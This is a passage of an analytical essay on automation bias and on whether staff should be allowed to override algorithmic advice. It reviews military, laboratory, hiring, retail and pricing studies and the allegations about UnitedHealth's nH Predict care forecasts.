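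In each test round, participants first gave their own answer. They then usually received a recommendation from a "team member" and could keep or change their answer. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood. Because the researchers knew each person's answer before the advice, they could attribute any change to it.

The adviser was an AI algorithm in some rounds and a human analyst in others. Participants sometimes read that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, and sometimes that it was still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random, so advisers described as extensively tested and trained were no more accurate than the others.

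People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. They were most likely to do so when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they preferred the AI. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those in the middle of the range and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

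This curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than the paper's title suggests, because it includes every change of answer, even from wrong to right. The fall at the upper end is also based on few people. Three-quarters of the scores were below about 0.31 on a scale that ran up to 0.86, and only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

Most participants were also bad at the task. They correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who has just learned that they do no better than chance has good reason to take advice, especially from a system described as extensively tested. Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers on the AI's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

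Horowitz and Kahn also found better evidence that knowing about AI helps. They looked at changes of answer that either corrected a mistake or introduced one. Among people who had done badly during practice, corrections made up about 50% of these changes for those who knew least about AI and nearly 70% for those who knew most. The advice was equally reliable for everyone, so the more knowledgeable people were choosing better when to accept it. They may have differed in other ways too, such as general education.

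### The same test at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. The researchers invited 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

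The main analysis used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer against the guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to AI, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

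The adjusted rates are about twice as high mainly because they have a different denominator. The 1,592 rounds are about what 702 people would produce by playing five easier rounds each and getting AI advice in 45% of them, so they include rounds with correct advice, in which nobody could be misled. The adjusted rates include only the 870 rounds, across both groups, in which the advice was wrong, so they are the better guide to how often wrong advice misleads people.

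Even these figures understate the influence of the advice, because they include people whose first answer was already wrong and who had no right answer to abandon. If first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds (52% of the time for the public and 77% for cadets), wrong advice changed about 35% of the public's right answers and 11% of the cadets'. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they suggest that the gap between the groups is larger than the published rates imply.

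Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This is hard to accept because the 45% is again a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of them. Taken literally, the figure would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. It probably includes everyone who kept their first answer, even those who had been right from the start and agreed with the AI, so it is a poor measure of aversion in either group.

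### Was it the training?

The finding that cadets were harder to mislead is better supported, although it depends on only 20 cadet errors. The 95% confidence intervals of the adjusted rates, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

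The study's own analysis gives little support to the part about AI. Once the model accounted for whether someone was a cadet, their background in AI made no detectable difference to whether they accepted wrong advice. Participants were not randomly assigned to West Point, which selects its students as well as training them. Cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

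The comparison has other weaknesses. The public survey was done in 2022, three years before the cadets' survey, and chatbots became widespread in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that matching pictures of aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the task, but it is less clear whether people's willingness to accept an AI's advice is also independent of such knowledge. The public sample also came from nine countries, and the adjusted comparison did not account for nationality. The cadets were volunteers, and no one in either group faced real consequences for a mistake. Trials with clinicians come closer to real working conditions.

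The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only if they received advice. A crew that has learned to wait for the alarm may make this kind of error.

Cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the public's rates were almost the same (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were accurate. But in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, and the cadets had no way of knowing that. People who take official assurances seriously are badly exposed when the assurances are false. The Patriot crews were in a similar position when the Army taught them to trust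 software that had misidentified aircraft in tests.

### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people deferred to the AI much more often. They asked 135 university students, and then 423 American adults online, to play the operator of an armed drone. Before starting, participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike.

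In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. After a robot gave its opinion, participants answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. It could not actually process the images. It agreed with the participant in half the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of whether the participant was right.

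When the robot disagreed, students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and online participants 67.3%. Students' accuracy fell from 72.1% on their first answers to 53.8% after a disagreement. In the online group it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Decisions about whether to fire changed at similar rates.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people changed their minds in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid robot that talked and gestured, and in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. Office workers may therefore also defer to recommendations they read on a screen.

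Were these participants being irrational? Suppose someone is right 72% of the time and believes that the robot is right 90% of the time. If the two make their mistakes independently, then when they disagree the chance that the robot is right is

(0.90 × 0.28) / (0.90 × 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.10) ≈ 0.78

Changing the answer is then more likely to be right. More generally, on a yes-or-no question it makes sense for a person to defer to the machine if it is the more accurate of the two. The online participants did think the robot was better at the task, rating its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Their mistake was believing this on so little evidence. They had seen the robot in a single practice trial, in which it was programmed to agree with them, and they never learned whether any of their later answers were right.

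Holbrook and colleagues found that people were more likely to keep their answers when they were confident or when they had been right. They were also less willing to change a classification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so the robot was less likely to persuade them to attack than to persuade them not to. The researchers acknowledge that the task bears no resemblance to how armed forces identify targets, and they say future studies should include people with relevant expertise.

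People's own accounts of machine advice can be very different. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) is a field study of advice on moral dilemmas in a military setting. Nobody advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly, and one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." People may well resist moral advice more than advice about what is in a photograph. But self-reports are also an unreliable measure of reliance. Participants in a study published by National Intelligence University (2023) said they relied more on an AI's advice when it came with a fuller explanation, yet their decisions showed no such increase.

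### Does it help to hold people accountable?

If people accept wrong advice because they do not bother to check it, making them answer for the result might help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simple flight simulator.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that gives an idea of how people behave on the same simulator without any special accountability. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching a map and a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

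Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted each one. All but one of these students followed at least one wrong instruction.

The aid still prevented more errors than it caused. Students who used it responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those without it. The users also underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. People can underrate a machine and still follow it when the evidence in front of them shows it is wrong, which supports the distinction Ibrahim and colleagues drew between trust and over-reliance.

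In the accountability experiment, students who had to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. When people are accountable for the quality of the result, agreeing with the machine gives them no special protection.

Shah and Bliss found a similar benefit in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017). In a simulated combat task, 52 students had to identify friends and enemies with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance.

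The results with professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested airline pilots in a flight simulator and found that making some of them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. Perhaps pilots already feel so accountable in their work that an experimenter can add little. Conscientious pilots may also both check more and describe themselves as accountable, without the feeling causing the checking. The researchers noticed the pattern after the experiment, which was therefore unable to distinguish between these explanations.

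There is little evidence for this idea, though many rules on human oversight depend on it. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, looked for published experiments on accountability and automation and found only the two with students. He also points out that an authority figure was present in both, whereas a real workplace rarely has one present all day.

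Wilkins cites a review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999), which found that accountability improves judgment most when people learn about it before they decide and do not know what their audience thinks. A mandate usually breaks the second condition because workers know that their employer wants them to use the tool. They may also have to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, as Home Office caseworkers do. An employer can hold workers accountable for accuracy, which penalises both accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice, or only for overrides, which pushes them to defer to the tool.

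### When there is nothing to check

In all these experiments, accountable people had independent evidence to examine. The students had gauges that were always right, the pilots had other instruments, and the participants in the combat task could look at the scene for themselves. Accountability seems to work mainly by getting people to look at such evidence. Without it, it is hard to see how accountability could help them tell good recommendations from bad ones.

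Accountability could even do harm. If an aid is right 94% of the time and the user knows nothing else about the case, always following it gives an error rate of 6%. Suppose fear of blame makes the user try harder, but they end up rejecting one recommendation in ten at random. They will then reject a correct recommendation in 9.4% of cases and accept a wrong one in 5.4%, for a total error rate of 14.8%.

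Real users usually know more than this. They may know that the aid does badly with a certain type of case, or remember something that conflicts with its advice. Accountability may also prompt them to ask for more time or pass the decision to someone who can see the data, which is useful if their employer allows it. If it does not, it would do more good to hold accountable the more senior people who have the test results and can decide whether to use the aid at all.

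Philosophical work on automation bias also supports treating unverifiable advice separately. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow the machine without consulting readily available evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which they know of such evidence and follow the machine anyway. The paper plausibly connects the weak form with negligence. But a person who follows wrong advice when no contrary evidence is available shows neither form of bias, and it would be odd to call them negligent.

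The West Point study had good reason to leave the harder rounds out of its test. In those rounds, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so nobody could verify the AI's answer, and accepting a wrong one was not clearly a lapse. But the reassuring result about cadets therefore applies only to advice they could check. A lay user whose employer keeps a system's data and workings secret is in a position more like that of the cadets in the harder rounds.

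The available evidence suggests that people defer more under those conditions. In the original nine-country survey, people changed their answers about 3.4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Some of those rounds also allowed less time, so the missing information may not be the only cause. Holbrook and colleagues' participants could not look at the symbol again and had only their memory to set against the robot's opinion, and they gave way in most disagreements. By the rough estimate above, young members of the public gave way about a third of the time when they could check the picture. The tasks differ in too many respects to attribute the whole gap to checking, but it is in the expected direction.

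People seem to use evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 online workers assess an AI system's verdicts on whether factual claims were true. The documents behind each verdict were a click away on the same screen, and participants overwhelmingly named them as the most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. In an early trial without a time limit, people often became so absorbed in the documents that they ignored the AI, and the researchers had to add a five-minute limit and change the question to get them to consider its verdict. But in an earlier study that Warren and colleagues describe, the sources were behind links to other websites, and participants opened at least one only 22 to 28% of the time. Small obstacles to checking can evidently matter a lot, and employers control many of them.

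### Nobody was under orders

None of these studies varies whether people are required to follow the machine's advice. The West Point cadets could always keep their first answer, the robot told its partners that the choice was theirs, and Warren and colleagues' participants could decline any verdict and ask for more research. Warren and colleagues did not vary access to the evidence either, since all participants had it. The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues comes closest because it took options away from some participants. However, it never removed the correct option, so it cannot show what happens when people have to act on bad advice.

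These experiments therefore measure how much people defer when they are free to refuse. People would probably defer more under a de facto mandate, when refusing could cost them their job, although an order might also provoke resistance or make people look harder for errors because they resent the tool. Kahn and colleagues note that procedures that call for soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants could cause harm even if no individual operator were biased, and they suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

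Such an experiment would need to order some participants to follow the machine's advice and leave others free to reject it. It should also vary whether participants can check the advice, and whether they are held accountable for the result or only for disobeying. The machine's accuracy would have to vary too, because it determines whether ordering people to comply helps. In the aircraft experiment, the cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft without help, while the AI was right half the time, so ordering them to follow it would have made their results much worse. The same order would probably have improved their results if the AI had been right 95% of the time.

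## Hiring tests and stock ordering as evidence for limiting overrides

Whether requiring people to follow a machine's advice improves results depends on how well they choose when they are free to reject it. In the laboratory studies, researchers often made the advice wrong on purpose, so following it led to mistakes. Employers, by contrast, usually buy a decision aid because it predicts well, and a few have let researchers measure what happened when staff overruled one. Some of these results strongly support requiring staff to follow the advice.

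### A hiring test at 15 firms

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms filling the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The median worker stayed only 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training. To reduce turnover, the firms bought an online test covering computer skills, personality, cognitive ability and work scenarios. Its supplier had matched earlier applicants' answers with their later performance, and used the results to score each new applicant green, yellow or red. About 48% scored green, 32% yellow and 20% red.

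The firms encouraged hiring managers to consider the test score but let them hire whomever they preferred. Hoffman and colleagues compared locations that adopted the test at different times and estimated that it still made new hires stay about 25% longer.

They then looked at what happened when managers went against the scores. They counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant ahead of an unhired green one, or a red applicant ahead of an unhired yellow or green one. Because some managers had more opportunity to do this than others, the researchers divided the count by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants and vacancies. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. Hiring the yellow applicant ahead of the two remaining greens counts as two exceptions. Hiring both yellows ahead of all three greens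 would have counted as six, so the manager's exception rate is 33%. The average rate was 22%, but it varied widely among the 445 managers.

A manager might make an exception because an interview revealed something the test had missed, or because the manager is overconfident or favours people with similar interests. If managers made exceptions only because they had good information, those who made more of them should have ended up with better hires. But their hires left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher went with stays about 6% shorter, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. Hoffman and colleagues infer that many exceptions came from bias or error.

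The researchers tested several other explanations. Managers might have accepted shorter stays to get faster workers, but the researchers found no sign of this in the six firms with data on output per hour. Some green applicants might have turned down offers, and the data did not record refusals. But the result held in groups with at least as many greens as vacancies, where it is less likely that every green had refused. The researchers also followed applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. These comparisons also leave out applicants who were never hired, who may have been weaker.

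This is good evidence that managers who often overruled the test did worse than managers who seldom did. It is weaker evidence for a complete ban on overruling it, because no firm in the study tried one. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting discretion mainly for managers who make many exceptions, and warn that limits could demoralise managers or waste the knowledge of good ones.

### Two experiments with spare parts

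In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report an experiment at a car parts retailer. Merchants, the staff responsible for particular products, could override a data-driven planning tool, and their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining products. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) points out that growing products have little sales history. The tool therefore has less data to work with, and a merchant's own knowledge is more useful.

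Overrides can also go wrong because staff are trying to please someone. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study of managers who could overrule a model's advice on which products shops should stock. For shops the company owned, only 7% of their overrides were towards not stocking a product. For independent shops, whose owners preferred to stock less, the figure was 37%, and the managers often rejected products that would probably have sold. Supermarket managers may also depart from automated order advice because the system minimises costs while their own incentives reward something else, as Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) note in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*.

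A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) found that profits were 4.92% higher when merchants could adjust the demand forecast than when the system ran without them. This may be because these merchants changed only an input, which the algorithm still used to calculate stock levels, whereas the merchants in the 2020 experiment overruled the tool's advice.

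The gains varied widely across the 17,476 products. According to the appendix by Kesavan and colleagues, about two-thirds of the total came from the 10% of products with the highest gross margins, and merchants slightly reduced profits in some low-margin groups. Merchants cut the average squared error of the forecasts by about 60% for growing products, which made up only 3% of the range. For established products, they changed the forecast about 80% of the time and left the error almost the same, although profits on the high-margin ones still rose.

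Other forecasting data are also mixed. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of products. Lowering a forecast usually helped, especially when the cut was large, while raising one was more likely to make it worse.

### When a ban raises the average

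The argument for restricting overrides comes down to a short calculation. Let r be the share of cases in which people override the advice, H the average result of those overrides, and A the average result the advice would have produced in the same cases. Allowing overrides changes the overall average by

r × (H − A)

If H is lower than A, banning overrides raises average performance. An employer who has measured both and found this has a strong argument for a ban, and staff confidence in their own judgment does not refute it. But the formula does not include the aid's overall accuracy. An aid that is right 95% of the time may still be wrong in most of the cases where people overrule it, if they choose those cases well.

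Laboratory studies suggest that people choose better between their own judgment and an AI's when they are better than the AI at the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing an AI's output. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone, and where the person was better, it did 0.46 better than the person alone.

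In one of these studies, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. Requiring everyone to accept the AI's answer would have raised accuracy by four percentage points. When the task was classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help, so the same rule would have lowered accuracy by 17 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

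The shortfall persists with newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments because most studies never tested the AI by itself. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is an alternative to having a person approve or reject the AI's whole answer.

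The experiments may understate how well people could perform. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. In those conditions, people and AI together tended to do better, particularly when the AI also explained its advice. No study varied the feedback itself, so feedback may not be the cause. The hiring managers were at a similar disadvantage. They generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to discover their mistakes.

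A ban would make that kind of learning harder. A firm that hires only green applicants learns nothing more about how yellow ones would have done, so it may not notice if the test stops working. Letting staff make a few exceptions and recording the results would continue to provide that evidence.

### Blocking only the overrides that look bad

Companies can give managers partial discretion, rather than full discretion or none. Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, sets discounts with an algorithm that its category managers can overrule. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments there. The managers follow fashion closely and may spot a trend before it appears in the sales data. But they set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm can vary it.

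In an experiment with 32,000 products, the company blocked some of the overrides it predicted would be poor for profits, and profits rose. In another experiment, with 650,000 products, every override was blocked. Revenue fell and profits did not change significantly. There was evidence that overrides with good predicted results had been raising profits, so a ban on all overrides would have removed helpful ones along with harmful ones.

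Bail judges differ in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues found that most did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Those judges appeared to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked more than other judges did, and to react less to highly salient events. An employer could in principle let only its best decision-makers overrule the system, but it would need enough recorded outcomes to tell skill from luck.

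Zalando's filter rates an override by comparing the predicted profit at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. If the manager knows something the prediction leaves out, the filter may block the override that matters most.

### A better average with more disasters

Averages can hide such cases. Suppose an aid makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 400 contain a minor error and 10 contain an error that could kill someone. Staff override 300 recommendations, and only 100 of those overrides are right. But those 100 correct 8 of the 10 dangerous errors, because the danger is obvious to someone on the spot. The other 200 overrides replace correct advice with minor errors.

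| | Overrides allowed | Overrides banned |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 508 | 400 |
| Severe errors | 2 | 10 |
| All errors | 510 | 410 |

The ban cuts the error rate from 5.1% to 4.1% but increases severe errors fivefold. It prevents 108 minor errors and adds 8 severe ones, so it does more harm than good if a severe error is more than 13.5 times as bad as a minor one. A trial with 1,000 recommendations would probably not reveal this, because it would contain only about one severe error.

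The numbers are invented, and in this example a mistaken override never causes severe harm. If 8 of the 200 mistaken overrides did, severe errors would be equally common with and without the ban, and the ban would be the better policy. An employer therefore needs to know how often overrides prevent severe harm and how often they cause it. Neither the hiring study nor the spare-parts experiments can provide those figures, because the worst outcomes they measured were a worker leaving early and a loss of profit.

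Those errors are also fairly easy to correct. A firm can replace a worker who leaves after a month, and a retailer can change a bad price the following week. The company sees the results quickly, in data it already collects. Even so, Zalando limited its smaller experiment to overrides it expected to perform badly, to reduce the business risk. Randomly blocking a nurse's overrides in an experiment would be much harder to justify.

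Staff in these companies were also allowed to override the advice. Where overriding puts jobs at risk, as care staff at a UnitedHealth company allege, people have reason to do it only when they are very sure. Their overrides may then be fewer and better than those in these studies, so banning them would help less.

### Whose errors remain

All these gains went to the employer. The hiring study measured success by how long workers stayed, and it didn't track what happened to rejected applicants. Workers with green scores stayed only about 11% longer than those with yellow scores, so many yellow applicants would have outlasted many green ones. Yet the firms hired about 19% of applicants and 48% scored green, so under a strict rule most yellow and red applicants would have had almost no chance. If the other firms using the test had the same rule, someone with an unlucky score could be rejected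 by all of them.

The studies also do not address who should be accountable for the errors that remain. One public-sector expert interviewed for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* said that a person's mistake usually has an explanation, such as a lack of care, while an algorithm's is harder to explain. Banning overrides could therefore reduce errors overall but increase the number that nobody can explain to the people affected.

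When a firm forbids exceptions because its managers judge candidates less well than the test does, the managers no longer make the decision. The firm cannot then fairly hold them responsible for a bad hire that the test selected. The people who chose the test, saw its error rate and wrote the rule should have to explain the result, because they had the control and knowledge that blame requires.

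## Care staff held to an algorithm's forecast at UnitedHealth

The hiring firms and retailers in those studies let staff overrule an algorithm and measured the results. At naviHealth, a company that manages rehabilitation care for its owner, the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, former staff say they could lose their jobs for overruling the algorithm too often. Some were therapists, who could check the algorithm far better than a Patriot crew could check a radar symbol because they could read a patient's records and talk to the people treating the patient. If their accounts are accurate, they often acted on forecasts they believed were wrong, so automation bias does little to explain their decisions. UnitedHealth disputes those accounts, and no court has yet decided who is right.

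The patients have Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. Medicare is the US public insurance scheme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. After a stroke or a broken hip, many patients move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that offers daily nursing or therapy. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days there after a three-day hospital stay. Medicare Advantage insurers save money when patients leave sooner. Nursing homes have the opposite incentive, and for decades some made large profits by keeping patients as long as they could.

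### A forecast built from other people's stays

Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated naviHealth in a 2023 series of articles, which The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces. The company's software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients. It estimates how much therapy the patient will need, when they will leave and what help they will need at home.

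STAT describes a staff member entering the details of a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. The software's questions included how much trouble he had eating with a spoon, and within minutes it estimated a stay of 17 days.

That figure reflects how long similar patients stayed. Medicare's test is whether this patient needs daily skilled care that in practice only a nursing facility can provide. Length of stay can differ a lot from need, because people also leave when their money runs out or a relative can take them in. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that the software therefore learns the inequalities of the existing system. Even a correct average is too short for many patients, so it makes a poor deadline for any individual.

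Several former employees nevertheless found nH Predict useful for understanding patients' needs, and one supported it because most people want to go home and are less likely to catch an infection there. Outsiders cannot tell how accurate it is. As of 2023, naviHealth had published no study of its performance and would not say exactly where the data came from.

### Extending a stay is the override

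According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 1,500 care coordinators, whom STAT calls case managers, review patients who are already in a facility. These nurses and therapists may approve more days but may not refuse them. A coordinator who can't establish that a patient still qualifies refers the case to a medical director, a doctor who reviews it and decides. The company has about 122 medical directors, who also handle requests for admission.

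Overruling the forecast therefore means approving days beyond it, and the company says a coordinator can do that without involving a doctor. But former staff told STAT that most of their requests for extensions failed, and that managers questioned whether people who repeatedly went past the predicted date needed retraining.

Some disagreements were about patients whose needs were fairly clear. In 2021 employees complained in internal messages that doctors had cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one of the doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company was not aware of these complaints, and that it trains its doctors to read every document in a case.

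### The 3% and 1% targets

According to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth set coordinators a target for 2022 of keeping stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had forecast, and tightened it to under 1% for 2023. The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group. If the software forecast a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them under the 2023 target. If one patient needed six extra days because of an infection, the other nine would have to go home a combined five days early to meet the target.

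The change from 3% to 1% may have been less severe than it sounds. The 2023 document said the total included "short stays", which happen when patients choose to recover at home or soon have to go back to hospital. The 2022 document did not mention them. Counting short stays would make the target easier to meet, but a patient who deteriorated and returned to hospital would then improve the coordinator's figures.

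A target like this is much harder for one person to meet than for a large company. Suppose a coordinator has 27 patients, as one of STAT's sources did, with an average forecast of 17 days. Suppose also that the forecasts are right on average, nobody stays longer than necessary, and actual stays vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of eight days. The group's average stay will still exceed the forecast by more than 1% about 46% of the time, by chance alone. Across tens of thousands of patients, these chance differences would almost cancel out.

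A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. The spokesperson said supervisors would look into why someone missed the target and would not apply it to an individual patient's care. But the documents listed the target among a coordinator's personal goals, and a presentation to staff tracked their monthly results against it.

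There is less evidence about discipline. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and the only former employee STAT named, said that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the one on length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so she might have been fired regardless of the length-of-stay goal. Two other former case managers, both anonymous, described pressure to follow the forecast. UnitedHealth says it does not judge employees solely on how closely they match the forecast.

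A coordinator's willingness to overrule advice depends on the penalties, which were uneven here. Extending a patient's stay immediately hurt the coordinator's figures, while the harm from leaving too soon fell mainly on the patient. Appeals didn't correct this imbalance, since Lynch said her supervisor also held a high number of appeals against her.

### What the company has sworn to

In February 2026 Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, stated under penalty of perjury that nH Predict helps staff and families prepare, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. She said that only medical directors deny coverage, using Medicare's criteria.

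Druga also confirmed that the forecast helps set the date when a coordinator reviews whether the patient still qualifies, although the coordinator has the final say over the schedule. So even by the company's account, the algorithm influences when coordinators consider ending coverage. STAT reports that managers told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date forecast.

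UnitedHealth Group's lawyers claimed more than Druga did. They wrote in their memorandum that medical directors "have never relied on nH Predict" to refuse admission to a nursing facility, citing a paragraph of her declaration. That paragraph describes a procedure, in place from 2019 until May 2023, under which staff ran an nH Predict report when they referred an admission request to a medical director. It does not state that the directors never relied on nH Predict. The doctors may have ignored these reports, but naviHealth produced them just when a doctor was about to decide.

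At least one naviHealth medical director cited nH Predict's forecast of a patient's stay when arguing that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, according to records STAT obtained. The patient, Frances Walter, was an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder in a Wisconsin nursing home in 2019, and the forecast was 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative".

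Walter's case contradicts a claim that naviHealth's doctors never used the forecasts. It is weaker evidence about UnitedHealth, because her insurer was Security Health Plan and UnitedHealth did not buy naviHealth until 2020. The patients suing UnitedHealth would need records from many more cases to show that its doctors relied on nH Predict systematically.

### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

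News reports and social media posts often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, traces the figure to the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against health insurers' practices, has no obvious motive to play the number down.

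Take 10,000 denials. If 0.2% of the patients appeal, there are 20 appeals, and a 90% reversal rate means that 18 succeed. Assume for simplicity that appeals always reach the right answer. Very different numbers of wrong denials could then produce the same result:

| Wrong denials out of 10,000 | Wrongly denied patients who appeal | Correctly denied patients who appeal | Appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
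| 1,000 (10%) | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 2 of 9,000 (0.02%) | 90% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 18 of 5,000 (0.36%) | 2 of 5,000 (0.04%) | 90% |
| 9,000 (90%) | 18 of 9,000 (0.2%) | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) | 90% |

The true error rate is probably below 90%, because people with good cases are probably more likely to appeal than people with bad ones. But for the rate to be as low as 10%, wrongly denied patients would have to be 81 times as likely to appeal as correctly denied ones, which is hard to believe. Whether someone appeals depends on more than the strength of the case. Holly Hennessy, whose mother had broken a leg, told STAT that she made about 100 phone calls after UnitedHealthcare stopped paying. A patient with dementia and no relatives may have an equally strong case and never appeal.

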